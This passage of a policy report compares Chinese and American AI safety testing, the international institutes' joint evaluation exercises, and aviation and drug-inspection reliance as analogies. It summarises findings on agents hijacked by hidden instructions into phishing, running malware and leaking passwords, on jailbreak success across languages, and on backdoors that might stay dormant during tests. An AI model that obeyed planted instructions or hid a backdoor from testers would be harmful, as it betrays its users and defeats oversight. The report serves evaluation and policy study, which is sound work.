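A separate, stricter test covers refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, geography and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything political.

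If a service misses any required result under one of the standard's headings, the assessor marks that heading "non-compliant". The standard sets no penalty, but under the Measures a provider needs the assessment to register a service, and the authorities can order corrections or suspend a service that breaks the rules. It is hard to tell how strictly they do this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

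None of the 31 risks mentions weapons or hacking by name. An assessor could treat instructions for a bomb as promoting terrorism, or as "other content" that the law prohibits. But the standard does not require assessors to measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, which is the main thing AISI and CAISI try to find out.

### What CAISI measured in DeepSeek's models

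President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence". CAISI published the first result on 30 September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises it. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

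The American models scored higher on almost every capability benchmark, but the margins varied widely. On CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, Opus 4 scored 67 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 37. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the scores were 90 and 89. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5-mini.

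To assess security, CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads while working for someone else. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

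The political test measured how often a model repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates for V3.1 of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

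### Objections to the method

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". According to Axios, members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices also cited the evaluation. The measurements may still be right, but a foreign government would want to check them before relying on them.

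*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Hartford, a developer of open models, objects that CAISI presented weaknesses as threats and points out that its report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) or stolen data. This is a fair correction to anyone who took the report to mean that DeepSeek spies on its users through the model. But CAISI's main security finding was that outsiders could hijack DeepSeek's agents, which would be dangerous even if the developer were honest.

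The jailbreak result has a different limitation, which is that a determined attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. The gap between 94 and 8 per cent matters more for businesses that offer DeepSeek's models to customers and want to prevent those customers from misusing them.

The political test is one-sided because it checks only for Chinese official narratives. It would not penalize a model for repeating a misleading claim by the American government. In a similar independent study, *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) put 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news to R1 and an OpenAI model in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, collecting 7,200 answers. They found more Chinese state propaganda in R1's answers than in the OpenAI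 model's, which supports CAISI's finding, though their test also measures only one country's propaganda.

Chinese state media can influence American models too. Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* that found such material in CulturaX, a public dataset that developers use to train models. The research did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated any American company's model, but it suggests one reason the American models in CAISI's test scored above zero.

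CAISI's results can also differ from what a user of a Chinese chatbot sees. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese open model's weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI warns that the developer's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. In Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with more than 100 prompts, gave almost identical refusals or official answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The two studies probably tested different models, which could explain the contrast, but a chatbot can also have filters that the downloaded weights lack. The Chinese standard applies to the service, so a provider could use such filters to help it pass.

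### How the findings changed

CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open models by August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). That article describes them as finding "deep ideological alignment" with the Communist Party, but only the first two measured it. In the second, from December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These figures can't be compared with the September ones, because CAISI had since expanded its question set. The three reports from 2026 have no political section, and CAISI doesn't explain why in its public reports.

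The cost comparison reversed in May 2026, when CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models in ability.

CAISI adapts a method from school examinations to compare models that have taken different sets of tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per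 cent of the time.

The security gap also narrowed. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, although it was less resistant than the closed American models to attacks that CAISI's automated system developed for the test. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused to develop working exploits when testers didn't state a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

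Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. Moonshot's new model completed the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. NIST published this assessment and the one of GLM-5.2 in July, after officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, so in practice the pause seems not to have applied to reports on Chinese models.

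### One question under both tests

The Chinese standard expects a model to answer questions on certain subjects, including China's geography. To use an invented example, a provider's set of such questions might include "Is Taiwan part of China?"

Suppose the model replies that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and that people on both sides of the strait long for reunification. A Chinese assessor would accept this answer. CAISI would compare it with a list of party talking points and score the model on the share it agreed with, so a higher score is worse. If the list for this question had four points (also an invented number) and the answer agreed with two, the model would score 50 per cent.

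The model might reply that the People's Republic claims Taiwan but has never governed it, and that the island elects its own government. This answer agrees with none of the talking points, so it would score 0 per cent in the American evaluation, the best possible result. A Chinese assessor would probably mark it as undermining national unity, and it would count towards the 100 unacceptable answers the model is allowed in 1,000.

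Refusing to answer doesn't solve the developer's problem. A refusal contains no talking points, so it might score well in CAISI's evaluation, but in China it would count towards the 5 per cent limit on refusals.

American politicians have criticised DeepSeek for this kind of compliance. The House Select Committee on China (2025) complained that DeepSeek's app relies on a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". A Chinese regulator could read that as evidence that DeepSeek was following the rules, so the two governments could agree on what a model said and still disagree about whether it had passed.

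### Separating values from measurements

The political questions are the clearest example of a value-dependent test, in which the correct answer depends on a country's laws or political beliefs. In a value-independent test, assessors from both countries would record the same result if they watched the same run. For example, they would agree on whether an agent sent the user's password to the attacker. The table sorts the main parts of the two governments' tests into these two categories.

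| Subject | Chinese standard | CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models | Depends on national law or values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political statements | Measures unacceptable answers | Measured agreement with party talking points until December 2025 | Yes |
| Discrimination, privacy, intellectual property | Measures unacceptable answers | No test | Largely |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Measures refusals, mainly of content that is illegal in China | Measures refusals of hacking and biology requests | Partly |
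| Hijacking and similar attacks | Checks documents and logs | Measures how often attacks succeed | No |
| Backdoors | Checks documents and records | No separate test | No |
| Hacking skill | No test | Measures tasks completed | No |

Refusals fall in between because someone has to decide what a model should refuse. Both governments would presumably want a model to refuse to help poison a water supply, but they would disagree about whether it should give advice on organising a protest. Many hacking tasks have legitimate uses, so CAISI reduced this problem in its hacking test by writing 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Two rivals could agree on such a list much more easily than on a general definition of harm.

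Even when a test result doesn't depend on a government's values, a government can accept the measurement and reject the conclusion another government draws from it. China and the United States could agree that a model completed a network attack in 1 of 10 attempts but disagree about whether that is acceptable.

### Whether rivals could accept the measurements

Britain and the United States have already shared a value-independent test of Kimi K3. A rival's test is harder to accept because the rival has reasons to mislead, but if the model is open, other governments can check the results instead of trusting them. When the American agency CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it first reran two benchmarks that the Chinese developer had reported, to make sure its own copy was working properly, and got the same results.

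Choosing the tests leaves more room for bias than running them. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 appeared to match American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI put the gap at eight months. Both sets of scores could be accurate, since they came from different benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a good safeguard against choosing ones that make a rival look bad. A government could reasonably ask for the same commitment before using a rival's overall ranking.

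Results that go against the tester's interests are easier to believe. CAISI had little reason to exaggerate when it reported that V4 was cheaper than its American counterpart or that public attacks had failed against GLM-5.2, so a Chinese official could give those findings more weight than Lutnick's remarks about American dominance.

At present, though, the Chinese assessment offers little in return. The standard calls for providers to inspect their models for backdoors and watch for injection attacks, which include the hidden instructions in CAISI's test. But the assessor checks only that the provider has suitable procedures and records of using them. The standard sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed, so a Chinese certificate of compliance could not replace CAISI's hijacking test unless China first measured the same thing.

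China and the United States also have unequal access to each other's models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but the best American models are closed, and China's testers are very unlikely to get versions without safeguards. In June 2026 the American government cut off even its allies' access to two of them. China therefore has no good way to check an American report on a closed American model, so relying on one would mean trusting a rival.

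Secrecy makes it harder for each country to check the other's tests. CAISI's hijacking and biology benchmarks are private, so Chinese testers could not repeat those tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons involve sensitive security information that could leak to the other side. Working together could also help a rival improve its AI or let it plant a backdoor in shared software. These seem to be sound reasons not to share weapons tests, even though the measurements don't depend on national values.

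The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". For example, a backdoor might stay inactive throughout a test. An ordinary American test could miss it too, so the warning is a good reason to distrust the model or develop better tests, but a weaker reason to prefer an American result to a Chinese one.

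Politics may be as large an obstacle as any of these. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" and warned against stretching the idea of national security, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). But he promised cooperation through a new Chinese-backed organisation that many see as a rival to American-led efforts. Washington is unlikely to accept test results from a body it regards as a competitor, whatever their quality.

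Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols and verification methods the most promising areas for rivals to cooperate on. They point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The parties agreed in advance on the sensors and their resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft or supply its own. American and Chinese testers could similarly agree on an open model, a set of tasks and a computing budget, then run the test separately and publish both scores. The hijacking attacks that CAISI collected from public sources would be a sensible starting point, since using them would not require either government to reveal secrets.

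## Joint tests: which results carry over from one country to another

Friendly governments have tried running the same test separately and comparing scores. In late 2024, institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points because of a software setting. Two larger exercises in 2025 also found differences that depend on the country, mainly in how well safeguards work in the local language. A government needs to know whether a difference comes from the test setup or from the country before it decides how much of a partner's work to redo.

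### What Britain and the United States shared in 2024

AISI and the American institute that later became CAISI jointly tested two models before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). For Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that each ran its own tests, but they helped each other improve their methods and interpret the findings. Britain did not publish its biology results for either model, so other governments could read only the American ones.

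The institutes also used different hacking tests. The Americans chose 40 public challenges, and the British used 47, of which 32 were private. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Claude solved 32.5 per cent of the American set, compared with 35 per cent for the best existing model. On the British tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, it solved 36 per cent, compared with 29. Claude was therefore behind on the American tasks and ahead on these British ones, but it was behind by only one challenge, 13 to 14.

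The results for o1 were the reverse. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives o1 45 per cent on the American set, against 35 for the best existing model, and 36 per cent on the British apprentice tasks, against 46. However, the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives both models 46 per cent on those British tasks, so one of the figures for o1 is presumably a mistake. A government that had read only NIST's summary might have thought o1 was worse at hacking than an existing model, although the technical report shows no difference between them on the British tasks.

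The version of o1 they tested also lacked some planned safeguards and had trouble using tools. The testers adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, and they made no claims about other versions. Both technical reports warn against reading the results as a sign that a model is safe to release.

The institutes agreed most clearly about safeguards, which they tested only on Claude. The American team tried public jailbreaks, the British team added private ones, and both usually bypassed the safeguards. Another government could have relied on this finding with little risk, because two teams had reached it with partly different methods.

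### One model, three scores

The international network of institutes began its joint testing with a pilot exercise in autumn 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks. The teams used no dangerous questions because they mainly wanted to compare their methods.

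On GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 school mathematics problems, the American team measured 96.4 per cent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the gap to how the software picked out the model's final answer and how much text the model could write while reasoning. Fixing this raised Singapore's score to 96.2, so the test setup had caused about three-fifths of the errors in its first run.

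This is a good argument for a second test, because the fault might have gone unnoticed if the other governments had relied on Singapore. But they could have caught it without repeating the whole benchmark. A correct run on 200 randomly chosen problems would have given about 96 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.96 × 0.04 / 200), or 1.4 points. The gap from 89.9 would have been too large to be chance. The teams also needed to see one another's code and transcripts to find the cause, so governments that keep their tests secret can discover that their scores differ without finding out why.

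The teams differed even more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. Britain measured 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the others used basic prompts. None of these scores is wrong, but the American one is closer to what a determined user could achieve, which matters more when testing whether a model is dangerous. The published margins of error, 0.4 points for Britain and 0.3 for the United States, are much smaller than the gap between their scores because they don't cover differences in prompting.

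### Ten languages

Nine members of the network took part in its February 2025 language exercise: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the EU. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran up to 699 prompts per language on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and the institutes' reviewers judged the answers.

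On average, English results carried over fairly well to other languages. The two models gave acceptable answers 85.1 and 73.7 per cent of the time, and no language fell more than about 15 points below English. Jailbreak results, however, carried over badly. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. South Korea's reviewers counted 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English.

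Differences between types of harm can also cancel out in an average. In French, the overall gap with English was about one point, but the models did 8 to 10 points worse against jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better on some privacy questions. A government that wants to rely on a partner's multilingual test should therefore ask for the score on each type of harm and find out which model the scores belong to. Vij and colleagues kept the two models' results anonymous, so nobody could use them to make a decision about either model.

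Some of the right answers depended on local law. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016. A prompt meant to get the model to infringe that copyright was therefore harmless in Canada. Translation could also change what a prompt tested. For example, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay.

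Some answers passed only because the model failed to interpret the question. Many of the Telugu answers had nothing to do with the prompt, and the reviewer marked them harmless. Such a model may give more harmful answers as its Telugu improves.

The exercise also tested whether another AI model could grade the answers. The model disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu. In one Japanese sample of 400 answers, the reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the model flagged only 41 of those. Relying on the model would have lowered the measured failure rate from about 20 per cent to about 10 per cent.

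The grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. It also missed a failure in French, where a model that was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012".

Human reviewers were not fully consistent either. South Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Reviewers could see the automated grader's verdicts while they worked, which may have made the grader look more reliable than it was.

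### Agents, tools and broken tasks

The same nine members tested AI agents in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the network's largest exercise so far. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and banking software. Depending on the task, an agent passed by refusing a malicious request, ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material it read, or completing an innocent task safely.

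Pass rates ranged from 33 to 57 per cent for one model and from 14 to 35 per cent for the other, depending on the language. The weaker model was safer in French, where it passed 35 per cent of tasks, than in English, where it passed 24 per cent. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46 per cent, the standard error is about 4 points, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

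Some of the larger gaps are misleading too. The weaker model leaked information less often in Farsi than in English, but Canada's testers concluded that this was because it was worse at using tools in Farsi. It would start a harmful task and fail to finish. They expect such models to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve, so a reassuring result in a language the model handles poorly may not hold for its successor.

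Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, with references to the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa. For the Hindi version, translators replaced these names with the Indian equivalents, Airtel and Airtel Money. Foreign testers could have run the tasks just as well, but they would have been less likely to think of them.

Automated grading was less reliable here than in the language exercise. Two grading models disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The errors were about as large as the differences between languages, so automated scores alone could not have reliably shown in which languages an agent was least safe.

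Britain led the hacking tests, with Australia and the EU's AI Office taking part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). This gave the AI Office practice in running such tests a year before its enforcement powers began. The three teams gave two open models the same tasks from two public benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench, and then changed one setting at a time.

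The choice of benchmark affected the results most. The stronger model solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks but only about a tenth of the harder Cybench tasks.

Tools and computing limits mattered less than the testers had expected. When they removed a tool, the models usually found another way to do the same thing. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely improved the scores. That result may not apply to stronger models such as Mythos Preview, which gained from higher limits. Making the models' answers more random made one model perform worse and hardly affected the other. Seah and colleagues swap these two models in their summary of key findings, so a partner that read only the summary would adjust the wrong one.

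Some failures were the testers' fault. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's, though a more capable model might have worked around the faults.

Such faults are a reason to be cautious about shared protocols. If every government uses the same benchmark, its mistakes affect all their results, so matching scores don't show that the scores are right. Partners could reduce this risk by agreeing on the settings but each adding some of their own tasks.

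### Which differences justify a national test

Of the causes of differing results, only language and local conditions are tied to a particular country.

| Cause | Does it justify a separate national test? | What would make a partner's result usable |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes, for safeguards | Local speakers adapt the prompts and judge the answers |
| Local law and facts | Yes, where they change the right answer | Tasks and pass criteria from the country concerned |
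| Model version | No, but someone has to test a changed model | An exact version name and a promise to report changes |
| Tool access and settings | No | The same tools, number of attempts and computing limits |
| Prompting effort | No | Scores with both basic and intensive prompting |
| Grading | Only where the partner lacks reviewers who know the language | Human checks on a sample, with the grader's error rate |

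Even for language and law, a government may not need an entirely separate test. Its specialists can write the tasks and judge the answers while a partner runs the model.

The models in these exercises are also well behind today's best, which probably handle Telugu and Kiswahili much better. The gaps in safeguards may have narrowed, so a government that wants to justify its own language tests should measure those gaps again on current models.

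### How smaller members divide the work

Several members already contribute in this way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the network's ten members did in the three exercises. Singapore and Britain helped lead all three and ran models in each. Japan co-led the language exercise, translated one dataset into ten languages and ran its own tests in Japanese. In the agent exercise, it translated and reviewed but has no recorded model runs. South Korea reviewed answers in the language exercise but ran its own experiments on randomness and model size in the agent exercise.

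Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs. Canada supplied the analysis of Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and Kenya supplied the analysis of Kiswahili. Kenya also wrote its fraud tasks, which Singapore ran and scored with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues point out that a rich country and a much poorer one ended up in similar positions, and that the records don't show whether either chose its role.

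They argue that members who contribute without controlling the methods or running the models remain dependent on those who do. They want every participant to get direct access to the models and lead part of an exercise. Direct access matters less for open models, which Canada could test for itself if it had the computing power. Their argument is stronger for grading, because the automated graders did worst in several languages whose speakers had little say in how it was done.

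The institutes are well suited to dividing the work because none of them is a regulator that must issue its own judgment on a model. Japan's is part of a government agency that promotes information technology, Singapore's is part of a university research centre, South Korea's is part of a state electronics research institute, and Canada's works largely through public research bodies.

The network has also narrowed its purpose. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the new focus as the science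 behind evaluation.

Comparable measurements would make reliance easier, but agreeing on how to measure does not commit a government to using a partner's results. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025.

South Korea is the only country in this group with a broad AI law that puts safety duties on developers of the largest models. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers whose models exceed a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report these measures to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order corrections, and a company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

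The Act allows the ministry to run a safety institute but does not require the institute to test every large model. South Korea could therefore check a developer's report against British or American results and reserve its own testers for Korean-language safeguards, which English results predicted poorly in the 2025 figures.

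## Aircraft, medicines and security products: where governments rely on each other's tests

Governments have long relied on foreign safety checks in industries where a mistake can kill people. European and American regulators approve each other's aircraft without repeating most of the work, skip most inspections of each other's drug factories, and accept foreign certificates for products such as firewalls. Each government still makes its own final decision, and the newest or most sensitive products usually get separate treatment. These arrangements took years to build, and a partner's poor check can do great damage, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

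### Aircraft: one full certification and a narrower second look

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies European ones. Each agency must also approve the other side's designs before its own airlines can fly them, so a European airline needs EASA's approval to fly a Boeing. EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, agreed with the FAA, govern how each agency uses the other's work. The current version dates from 2023 and was amended in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

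For minor design changes and most repairs, the importing agency accepts the exporting agency's approval and issues none of its own. Some larger changes need a new certificate, but if they involve nothing unusual, the importing agency issues it within 15 working days without a technical review. It examines almost all new aircraft types itself, but examines major changes only if they meet certain criteria. One criterion is new technology, which the procedures define as technology new to the importing agency. EASA can therefore insist on reviewing technology that the FAA already knows well.

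Even then, the importing agency examines only what it lists in a work plan. The exporting agency checks everything else, applying the importing agency's rules where the two sets differ. The importing agency's pilots may fly the aircraft to get to know it, but not to repeat the exporting agency's checks. Both agencies also record the hours they spend on each other's designs, aiming to reduce that time.

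To maintain trust, the agencies tell each other about changes in their laws, key staff and the work they delegate to industry. They also audit a sample of each other's approvals, but can't use an audit to reopen a certificate unless they find an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules. One weak point is that the exporting agency decides whether a change is routine. An importing agency that disagrees must still process the application and raise its concerns later.

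Each agency remains responsible for safety in its own territory. It has a right to the design data and can issue its own safety orders, including orders to ground an aircraft. The procedures cover only civil aircraft. The agencies handle case by case any special-purpose aircraft that don't qualify for a standard certificate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, nearly five years after Boeing applied. The aircraft had a new software function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down in certain conditions to make the aircraft easier to handle. MCAS relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down repeatedly when that sensor failed. Two aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

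The FAA then invited nine foreign authorities and NASA to review how it had certified the flight controls. Hart (2019), who chaired the review team, said in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* that this was the first time an aviation regulator had volunteered for such an international review and published the result.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's documents never assessed the flight control function MCAS as a whole, and that Boeing did not update all of them when the design of MCAS changed. The FAA had delegated a large share of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and knew too little about MCAS to judge their work independently. The FAA office overseeing Boeing may also have had too few specialists, and the review team heard reports of undue pressure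 on the Boeing employees.

EASA had relied on this work. AirlineRatings' *European safety agency set to re-certify 737 MAX* reports that EASA later insisted on reviewing safety-critical components that it had left to the FAA the first time. An earlier European review might not have caught the fault, because EASA's engineers would have had to work from the same scattered documents, but they would have had a chance to question Boeing's assumptions.

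Lighter rules on reliance were not to blame, because the FAA had certified the MAX six months before the two agencies signed them. ISHN, a trade magazine, reported that the revision, signed in September 2017, let the agencies accept more of each other's approvals without technical involvement.

EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. BloombergQuint's *Europe Says 737 Max Won’t Fly Until Its Design Review Complete* describes this as a break with convention. On 1 April, EASA told the FAA that there would be "no delegation" on the safety approval, according to the BBC's *Europe will not accept US verdict on 737 Max safety*. Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety* lists EASA's conditions for letting the aircraft return:

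1. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself.
2. EASA had to complete a broader, independent review of the design.
3. Investigators had to understand the two crashes well enough.
4. Flight crews had to have adequate training.

AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reports that Patrick Ky, then EASA's head, said an agency with 800 staff could not dissect every manufacturer's software analysis, but that "everything that is safety-critical has to be seen and validated by us".

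According to EASA (2020), about 20 experts worked on the review for about 20 months. That is more than 30 person-years if they worked on nothing else. They started with MCAS and then reviewed the entire flight control system, and a closer study of the wiring led to another design change. EASA and the FAA required the same changes to the aircraft. EASA differed mainly in allowing pilots to stop a false stall warning from shaking the control column, and in temporarily banning the autopilot for certain precision landings. Boeing also agreed to make the aircraft more resistant to sensor failures. Fortune (2020) reports that EASA had demanded this upgrade and that it would take another 20 to 24 months.

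EASA's review may still have been useful despite the similar outcome, because the two agencies worked together throughout and could learn from each other's findings. But the resources it took show why EASA could not review every American aircraft this way. EASA withdrew its trust for one aircraft but kept the wider agreement, and the 2023 procedures still refer to "mutual confidence".

When regulators grounded the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013, the faults were mechanical, so the country that built the aircraft led the decision on when it could fly again. The MAX crashes involved how pilots and automation worked together, so Hart argued that every country that trains pilots needed a say. AI safeguards raise a similar issue because their strength depends partly on the language people use.

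### Medicines: inspecting each other's inspectors

American and European regulators still decide separately whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell. But they rely on each other's factory inspections, which check that a plant has sound equipment, procedures, records and laboratories.

Even this limited form of reliance took two decades. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that covered drug factories, but they never fully implemented that part, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). They tried again in 2014. The EU already had a programme in which inspectors from two member states audited the inspectorate of a third, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent observers. On the first of these visits, British and Norwegian auditors examined Sweden's inspectorate, according to RAPS (2017), a professional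 association for regulatory staff.

*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) explains that the FDA observed audits of all 28 national inspectorates. It checked their conflict-of-interest rules and arranged confidentiality commitments with each so that they could exchange unpublished reports. The EU assessed the FDA in return.

The EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) barred the inspection provisions from taking effect until the FDA had assessed at least eight European authorities. The provisions took effect in November 2017, and the FDA approved the last of the 28 authorities, Slovakia's, in July 2019. It did not finish assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines until May 2026.

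Under the decision, accepting a partner's report means relying on its "factual findings". If a French inspector reports that a factory failed to keep records of its cleaning, the FDA accepts that as fact but decides for itself whether to act. The two sides don't need identical procedures, as long as the inspections give each enough information to apply its own rules.

A regulator can reject a particular report if it finds serious inconsistencies or has evidence of a dangerous product, but it must give its reasons. It can also ask the partner for a new inspection or carry out its own. The decision describes such inspections as an exception to normal practice, and the host authority may join them. If a regulator loses confidence in an inspectorate, it can suspend recognition, again with reasons, until the two sides agree to restore it or the inspectorate passes a new assessment. Reports from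 before the suspension normally remain acceptable.

The agreement permanently excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, as well as veterinary vaccines and similar products. It does not yet cover human vaccines or medicines made from plasma, though the two sides may add them later. It also excludes experimental medicines and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, for now.

By December 2019, the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports, according to Abdoo. That is about six a month since the agreement took effect, though for most of that time not all 28 authorities had joined. The EU had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 for the EU. These figures measure work saved and don't show whether medicines became safer. A committee of the US National Academies found surprisingly little data anywhere on the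 successes and problems of such agreements.

Regulators have gradually extended their trust beyond the original agreement. EU importers of human medicines no longer have to retest each batch from the United States if the American manufacturer has already done the required tests. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been free to decide case by case whether to rely on FDA inspections in other countries. The FDA has similar agreements with Switzerland and Britain, according to its page *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

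### Security products: recognition up to a level

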